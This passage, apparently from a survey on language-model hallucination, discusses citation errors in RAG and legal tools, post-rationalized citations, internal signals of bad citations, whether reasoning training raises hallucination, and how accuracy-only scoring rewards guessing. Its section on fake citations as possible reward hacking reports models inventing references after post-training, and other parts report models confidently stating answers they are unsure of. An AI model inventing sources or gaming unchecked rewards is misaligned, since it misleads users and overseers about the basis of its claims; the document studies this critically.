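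The experiment supports the part of Sun and colleagues' account that concerns the document. In many of these failures, the model had information from the evidence that favored the right token, but not enough to outweigh a competing token. Chen and colleagues did not measure why the competing token scored higher. Late FFNs may have raised its score, but other heads or the wording of the response so far could also have done so. Nguyen and colleagues' method of splitting a margin into the signed contribution of each head and FFN could distinguish these possibilities if applied to the same tokens.

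Even when the document's contribution was amplified sixteenfold (β = 16), nearly 40% of the continuations lacked the supported fact, and the share that chose the supported token had stopped rising at β = 4. When the models had broken a rule in the prompt instead of misreporting a fact, the margins were between −11 and −19, and even sixteenfold amplification never made them choose the right token. Amplification seems to work mainly when the supported token is already a plausible candidate.

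## When the citation does not support the claim

Many RAG systems attach citations to their answers so that users can check them. A citation is a claim about where the information comes from, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right. Studies of citation errors measure three different failures, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

Sometimes the cited source does not exist. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist.

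Other citations point to a real source that does not support the claim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give the example of an answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. *Miranda* is about police questioning, and the relevant case is *Obergefell v. Hodges*. A reader has to know the source or look it up to notice the error. To demonstrate this, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) cite Shakespeare's *Sonnets* in the introduction to *FACTUM* as evidence that citations increase trust, then disclose in a closing note that the reference was deliberately false.

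A model can also cite a source that supports its claim but that it did not use to produce the claim. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. A reader cannot detect it by checking the page, because the answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had used the page. The user may be misled about how reliable the system is, because a model that answers from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong.

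### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a retest of 50 well-known findings about language models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, but some other models still did.

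Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that at most about a fifth of the original effect remains in the trend they fitted to 20 models. If the effect is the share of invented references, that share could still be as high as 11%. Their test checks only whether the cited works exist, so a model could pass it by citing real papers that have nothing to do with its claims.

The improvement is uneven. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and their success rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Models could also find a real paper and describe it wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the correct authors less than half as often. A typical error was to keep the real first author and invent the coauthors. (Reasoning models can also distort a real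 record to make it fit the user's instructions.)

Invented references have become more common in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result because more authors now use language models, so the total can rise even if models invent references less often. Papers from 2025 also predate the newest models.

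The usual explanation for invented references is that the model does not know a suitable source and writes something that looks like one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training also encourages this. An invented reference earns as much credit as a real one if the people or programs that score answers during training do not look it up. Naboulsi asked open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, at different stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invention rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Some of the measured rates are too high because the judge that looked up the references sometimes failed to confirm real works.

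The stronger evidence comes from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in post-trained models but not in the original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Length alone does not explain the increase, because asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect than asking for citations, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in the one Naboulsi preregistered.

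Neither result shows that the reward is the cause. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invention most on the questions that most encouraged it, but no such pattern appeared. Post-trained models may be better at following instructions, so they supply sources, real or invented, when a user asks for them. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". A proper test would train the same model with different rewards.

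### Real cases, wrong law

A RAG system can largely prevent invented references because software can check that each citation points to a document in its database. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations for its research tool, Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues point out that this claim is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would also meet that standard, even when the case was irrelevant.

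They tested Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, between March and May 2024. The 202 questions covered general legal research, differences between jurisdictions, false premises and simple facts about cases. The researchers graded the answers by hand, and a second grader gave the same final label in 85.4% of a sample of 48.

The study calls a correct answer misgrounded if, for a key claim, it misinterprets the source it cites or cites one that does not apply. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A correct answer with no citation counts as incomplete. This standard is stricter than agreement with the retrieved text. If the system retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, the answer matches its documents but is still misgrounded, because a lawyer could not rely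 on it.

| Tool | Hallucinated answers | Poor retrieval | Inapplicable authority | Reasoning error | Agreeing with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% | 0% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% | 3% |

The last four columns show the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have several causes, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

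The hallucination rates don't measure how often the tools cited badly, because Magesh and colleagues assessed grounding only for correct answers. An answer that was both false and badly cited counted as incorrect. The rates also don't show how often each tool answered. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of questions and accurate ones to about 20%. Excluding incomplete responses, nearly half of its answers were therefore hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

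In a typical retrieval failure, Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, and relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. An inapplicable authority can look just as convincing, as when the same tool was asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule and cited a case about deadlines in tax court.

The documents Westlaw retrieved often seemed relevant, but the model misread them. It wrote that a court had recognized players' ownership of the content they created in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Such errors resemble those in which a model has the right text but departs from it. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims that could be wrong.

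A case can also be real, current and on the right topic but say the opposite of what the answer claims. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars from a case called *Arturo D.* as valid law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*

The breakdown of causes is less certain than the rates. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received. When a model cited the wrong authority, they could not tell whether it had failed to use a crucial passage or never received it. Lexis+ AI produced only about 35 hallucinated answers, so classifying a few of them differently would noticeably change its percentages. The figures for all three products describe versions from 2024, not current ones, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests.

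Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations in a second pass that left out any case flagged in Westlaw's database as no longer good law. If so, the tool omitted the sources of the claims that most needed checking. The researchers had no access to the software and could not confirm this explanation.

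### Documents attached after the answer

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The last condition distinguishes this from the faithfulness of an answer, which requires only that the answer agree with the documents.

Suppose document 1 reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model used document 1 to answer and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from memory and then found document 1 to cite, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. If it cites document 2 only because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalized and wrong.

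To look for this kind of word matching, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a cited statement from each answer, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
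3. They appended those words to a different document, without any context that would make them evidence for the answer.
4. They ran the question again with the altered document in the input and checked whether the model now cited it for the same statement.

The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When the researchers had appended the words to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 such cases, or 12%. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

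Wallat and colleagues measured how often the model cited a document containing a planted phrase. They conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, but the experiment did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations have no causal connection to the answer. The model may have taken "Emperor penguin" from the original passage and then added the altered document as a second source. The extra citation would then be wrong, but the answer would not have come from memory.

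The difference between random and relevant documents can also be explained without post-rationalization. A page about penguins with "Emperor penguin" appended is closer to real evidence than a page about tax with the same words appended. Cohere's prompt also has the model first predict which documents are relevant and which to cite, then write the answer without citations, and finally rewrite it with them. The model probably rules out a random document in the first step. But the prompt also makes post-rationalization easy, because the answer already exists when the model inserts the citations.

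A more direct test would change the fact itself. Wallat and colleagues list this as another requirement of faithful citation but did not test it. If document 1 named Bonn as the capital and the model still answered "Berlin", the answer would evidently not depend on that document. But another retrieved passage might have supplied "Berlin", so researchers would have to change every passage that contains the fact. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, and they acknowledge that the planted words might have changed how it arrived at the answer.

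### Signals at the moment of citation

Dassen and colleagues looked inside language models for signs of a bad citation. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write long reports from up to 15 documents, citing them in the form "[Source: 1]". They then used a larger Llama model to check whether each cited document supported the sentence, and it rejected 93 of the 3B model's 301 citations and 107 of the 8B model's 572. On a sample of 100, its agreement with human assessors was fairly good (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

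They then computed four scores from the model's internal state at the digit that identifies the source. Parametric force is the length of the vector that an FFN adds to the residual stream. Pathway alignment compares that vector with the one from the attention heads in the same layer:

parametric force = ‖v_FFN‖

pathway alignment = (v_attn · v_FFN) / (‖v_attn‖ ‖v_FFN‖)

If the heads add (2, 0) and the FFN adds (6, 0), the force is 6 and the alignment is 1. If the FFN adds (−6, 0) instead, the force is still 6, but the alignment is −1 because the two vectors point in opposite directions.

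| Score | What it measures | Correct citations in the 3B model | Correct citations in the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | Similarity between the digit's final state and the document text that a head attends to | Higher | Inconsistent |
| Attention-sink use | Share of attention on the first token of the input | Higher | Higher |
| Parametric force | Size of the FFN's contribution | Higher | Higher |
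| Pathway alignment | Agreement between the contributions of the heads and the FFN | Higher | Inconsistent |

Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Dassen and colleagues believe this sink helps the model combine information from a long input.

The result for parametric force appears to contradict *ReDeEP*, in which Sun and colleagues attributed hallucination to too much parametric knowledge. Dassen and colleagues argue that a strong FFN contribution helps when it confirms the information that attention heads retrieve from the context, and that a bad citation results from poor coordination between the FFNs and the attention heads.

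The two studies measured different things, however. Sun and colleagues measured how much the FFNs changed the predicted words of a response, while Dassen and colleagues measured the size of the FFNs' contribution at a single citation digit. Documents are numbered afresh in each prompt, so the model cannot have learned in training that "1" is the right source, and a large contribution at that digit need not be a recalled fact. Both patterns could therefore hold in the same model.

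The evidence for coordination is also weak. In the 8B model, one version of pathway alignment was higher for correct citations and another was lower, yet classifiers using the two versions performed almost identically, with AUCs of 0.736 and 0.737. Dassen and colleagues base their account of the larger model on the second version, and infer that its heads and FFNs contribute separate information instead of reinforcing each other. They did not alter the model's internal state to see whether its citations changed.

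Post-rationalization could explain the higher parametric force. A model that already knows a fact may find a matching document more easily, so its correct citations would come with stronger signs of memory. Dassen and colleagues reply that correct citations also require grounding in the documents, but their measure of grounding was inconsistent in the 8B model. Their labels don't show whether the model used the document it cited, because the judge checked only whether the document supported the sentence.

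The combined scores detected bad citations better than the method of Sun and colleagues did. The reported gain of up to 37.5% in AUC comes from a comparison with a weak version of that older method, which had an AUC of 0.536 on the 8B model. The older method reached 0.613 with a different classifier, and perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the model's text is by its own predictions, reached 0.670. The best new detector had a recall of 0.688 and a precision of 0.334. At those rates, it would catch about 74 of the 107 bad citations among the 8B model's 572 and wrongly flag about 147 good ones.

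## Whether reasoning training raises hallucination rates

Researchers usually test reasoning models on closed-book questions, which come without documents, so a wrong answer is a failure of factuality rather than faithfulness. In 2025, two leading developers reported opposite results on such questions. In April, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, or safety test report, showing that its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini both hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1. Earlier that year, DeepSeek had reported that its model R1 improved on a similar test.

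OpenAI measured accuracy and hallucination rate on two sets of questions. SimpleQA contains about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks about people.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | PersonQA: accuracy | PersonQA: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

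On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 but also gave more correct answers. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor results to its small size, since smaller models contain less knowledge about the world.

The card does not specify what the rates are percentages of. They are probably shares of all questions, because each model's accuracy and hallucination rates would add up to 100% if they were shares of the answers given. On that reading, o1 left 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. This fits OpenAI's explanation, though o3 may also have done worse on some questions that o1 answered. Outsiders cannot check, because PersonQA is an internal test. Willison (2025)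 noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of it.

Since o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, comparing them cannot show what reasoning training does to an ordinary model. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and chat model V3 are a better pair because they come from the same base model.

### Twelve models and their ordinary counterparts

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, suspected that the conflicting reports reflected differences in training. They grouped 12 released reasoning models by whether they were trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or fine-tuning alone, usually by distillation. They then compared each model with a non-reasoning model as close as possible to its starting point.

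The models answered questions from SimpleQA, which were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and 17,944 easier questions from TriviaQA. TriviaQA normally supplies a Wikipedia excerpt with each question, but Yao and colleagues left the excerpts out so that the models had to rely on knowledge stored in their parameters. Qwen3-32B judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after reasoning training. Where the model from before the training was unavailable, the table uses the nearest available substitute.

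| Training | Ordinary model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B → GLM-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
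| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
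| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests. The three models trained only with reinforcement learning lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and one of them, MiMo-7B, lost about two-thirds of its correct answers. The five distilled models had mixed results on the individual tests, but their average scores across the two tests all fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. They suggest that a well-trained model uses its reasoning trace to write out facts it knows and combine them, while a distilled model may learn only the trace's form.

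The comparisons in the first group are less uniform than the table suggests. Qwen3-32B can reason or answer directly, and Yao and colleagues compared these two modes. Its gain shows that reasoning before answering helped, but not whether reasoning training did, because both modes had the same training. R1 and GLM-Z1-9B were compared with finished chat models, which may decline questions that a base model would guess at. Declining lowers accuracy, so a chat model may be easier to beat than a base model. Only GLM-Z1-32B was compared with a base model. Its gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA could be due to chance alone, but its gain on TriviaQA is too large for that.

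The groups also differ in ways other than their training stages. Companies use the full pipeline for their flagship models, while models trained with reinforcement learning alone are usually intermediate products. Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their own models, and they acknowledge that differences in data and training schedules may have affected the results.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of hallucination. The judge could mark a response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but Yao and colleagues published only the share of correct responses. The fall in MiMo-7B's score could therefore come from more false answers, more refusals or more reasoning traces that never reached an answer.

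### Loops, mismatched answers and confidence

To find out how the errors arose, Yao and colleagues collected wrong answers from one model in each group and had Qwen3-32B check them for two behaviors. In flaw repetition, the reasoning trace repeats the same flawed idea in slightly different words, sometimes until the model runs out of space. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the trace reached.

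| Training | Flaw repetition: SimpleQA | Flaw repetition: TriviaQA | Mismatch: SimpleQA | Mismatch: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages (GLM-Z1-32B) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only (DeepMath-Zero) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning only (a distilled Qwen model) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

In one case, DeepMath-Zero had to recall what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear. Its trace repeated a false quotation beginning "Life is a game of fear" over and over and never produced an answer. In another, the distilled model had to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. The trace settled on Freddie Keppard, with some doubt, but the final answer was Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct. (The band was in fact Jelly Roll Morton's, so the mismatch is real, but both names are wrong.)

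Both behaviors were more common after partial training, but together they appeared in at most about 22% of any model's wrong answers, so most of the errors need another explanation. It is also doubtful that a loop that ends without an answer counts as hallucination. DeepMath-Zero's response to the *House of the Dragon* question gave no false answer, but it lowered the accuracy score as much as one would have.

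Yao and colleagues looked for a deeper cause in calibration. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the most frequent answer. The model's confidence was the share of the ten responses that gave this answer. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

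Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten on each of 100 questions, but is right on only 60 of them. On each of another 100 questions, it gives the same answer five times out of ten and is right on 50. The gaps between consistency and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15.

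Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-Z1-32B, which had both training stages. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The last increase is too small to mean much, because the distilled model and its base model ran with different sampling settings, which change how much responses vary and so directly affect this measure of confidence. The distilled model was also almost as well calibrated as GLM-Z1-32B.

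Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models still held information about their own uncertainty without expressing it. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal state at the end of the question to predict whether the answer will be right. They report that the probe's accuracy rose for two models with both training stages but fell sharply for three with only one, from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero. They infer that partial training erases some of the information.

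The published numbers are probably not probe results. Nine of the ten match the models' TriviaQA accuracies to the decimal place. The exception is MiMo-7B-Base, with 53.9% instead of 45.4%. A probe that always predicted "right" would score close to the model's accuracy, but Yao and colleagues tested the probe on a random fifth of the questions, so the two values should still differ slightly. The 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is also implausible as a probe score, because a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%. Most likely, someone copied the wrong figures into the May 2025 version of the paper. Until the correct figures are published, the experiment doesn't support the claim that training erases this information.

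Yao and colleagues also considered whether models forget facts when training changes their weights too much. GLM-Z1-32B's weights changed nearly 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM-Z1-32B improved while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The size of the change does not predict the loss, although a small change to important weights could still do damage.

### Measurements that favor V3 over R1

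Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, and the conference version has a blunter title, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models on three tests:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model writes an answer, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 judges whether it is truthful.
- HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese, which GPT-4 judges in the same way.
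- HaluEval gives the model a question with two candidate answers, one factually correct and one false, and the model has to pick the correct one. Li and Ng used its 10,000 question-answering items.

The hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers on the first two tests and the share of wrong choices on HaluEval. The table shows Li and Ng's published scores converted to these rates.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
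|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.8% | 48.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 37.4% | 46.9% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 37.6% | 29.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 63.3% | 87.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 91.2% | 85.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 61.6% | 68.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 93.1% | 88.4% | 96.9% |

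R1 did worse than V3 on every test, and the distilled models did far worse than their ordinary counterparts. But o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test. Li and Ng drew their conclusion from six pairs of models that did not include OpenAI's, whose scores appear only in a later table. The OpenAI pair is a clear exception to the claim in their paper's title, although comparing two finished commercial models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

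The HaluEval figures are questionable. A model that chose at random would be wrong half the time, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was wrong 88.4% of the time. A model is unlikely to know the right answer and systematically pick the other, so many of its responses probably broke off early or did not follow the required format. Li and Ng mention incomplete output as one source of error. The two ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also did worse than chance. R1's 48.2% is close to random guessing, which is odd for a model that outperformed V3 on SimpleQA.

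Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval responses in which R1 was wrong and V3 was right. The most common problem was a false step in R1's trace. The second most common was that R1 reached the right answer in its trace but ended with a wrong one. Li and Ng suspect that the cause is training that rewards only the final answer. The count cannot confirm this, because most wrong answers will follow from false steps, whatever caused those steps.

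### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that distilled models usually do worse than the models they were trained from. Their results conflict for models trained with the full pipeline. The clearest example is R1, which did better than V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' tests but worse on all three of Li and Ng's. Hu and colleagues, whose survey Yao co-wrote, describe the effect of full pipelines as still under debate.

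Differences between the tasks may partly explain the results. SimpleQA and TriviaQA require a model to recall a fact, and a long trace can help by bringing related facts together. TruthfulQA tests whether the model resists a popular falsehood, and HaluEval tests whether it rejects a plausible wrong answer. A long trace might give the model more chances to reason its way into accepting either error. Neither study tested this, for example by varying the length of R1's traces on the same questions.

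The treatment of abstention may matter more. Yao and colleagues' accuracy figures give an abstention the same score as a false answer, while TruthfulQA's original rules count a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful. A model that begins to guess instead of abstaining can therefore improve on SimpleQA and get worse on TruthfulQA even if its knowledge hasn't changed. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Li and Ng reported how often R1 and V3 abstained, so their results don't show how much of the gap this explains. Abstention cannot explain the HaluEval result, because the model had to choose one of two answers.

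Hallucination rates on OpenAI's PersonQA depend heavily on how they are measured. The following values again assume that the published rates are shares of all questions.

| Measure | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 47% | 59% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 16% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | 30% | 80% |
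| Correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 31 | 26 |

o3 does better than o1 on the first measure and slightly worse on the last. On the three in between, its hallucination rate is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of o1. The fourth measure differs most between the two models because it measures what a model does when it does not produce the right answer, and o3 rarely abstained.

### Rates for current models

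Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the fourth and fifth measures in its Omniscience benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

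When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than correct ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best models have since improved greatly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore roughly 57%.

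Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which means they answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, a rate it reached by declining to answer rather than by knowing more. Before the revision, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results was 1%, for an even smaller model without reasoning.

Artificial Analysis also ran Fable 5.2 at several levels of effort, which allows a limited test of reasoning itself. At the "high", "extra high" and "max" settings, the model's accuracy was 77%, 78% and 79%, and its net score was 64, 65 and 67. The implied share of wrong answers was 13%, 13% and 12%. More effort therefore helped slightly and did not increase the share of wrong answers. This comparison varies effort at answer time, so it does not show the effect of reasoning training.

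Hallucination rates are higher in longer conversations. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts with 950 difficult questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model adds two follow-up questions to each, so an early error can affect later answers. The models must cite a source for their factual claims, and a judge searches the web for evidence and reads it. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail this check, so it includes bad citations as well as false statements.

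The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Its rate without search was about 60%, so retrieval roughly halved its errors. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 38.2% with search. These models date from late 2025, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the rates do not describe ordinary use of current models.

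Developers' figures for 2026 are lower but harder to interpret. On September 3, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later that day and had restored the original values by the following evening. OpenAI attributed the revisions to normal variation between test runs and to fixes meant to give the best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card hardly describes the test and doesn't even give the number of questions. Because OpenAI hasn't published a definition of the rate, nobody outside the company can compare Astra's 4.2% with o3's 33% on PersonQA.

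*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, presents results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sorts the model's answers into correct, incorrect and unsure. One test asks, in 12 languages, about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of these questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. It had the lowest share of wrong answers of the models tested, mainly because it abstained so often.

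Some later Claude models were less cautious. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer that it was unsure of. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. According to Anthropic, it gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. On PersonQA, o3's net score was similarly lower than o1's.

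## How rewards for correct answers teach guessing

On PersonQA, o3 abstained less often than o1 and gave more wrong answers. One proposed cause of such changes is the reward that developers use in training. An outcome reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a model gets no more reward for abstaining than for making up an answer.

### The payoff for a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument about benchmarks, most of which use the same scoring. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is then the better choice even when p is 1%. The balance changes if a wrong answer costs L points:

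expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the probability of being correct, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. (The 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which actually gives 67%.) The argument also holds for RAG, because without a penalty, a model still loses no points by guessing when the search fails to find the answer.

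Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper surveyed give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, shows how this affects rankings. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it abstains more.

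Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two responses inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would have a reason to reject the remedy. They propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

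The payoff explains why a model would answer when unsure, but not where its false answers come from. The 2025 paper traces many of them to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Any pretrained model can also serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of errors in the text that the model generates then satisfies

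err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V| / |E| is small, and δ is usually small after pretraining. A model that misclassifies 10% of the statements will therefore generate false ones almost 20% of the time or more.

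Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a birthday that appears once in the training data does not. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can make δ large, so this bound does not make hallucination inevitable in finished models. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

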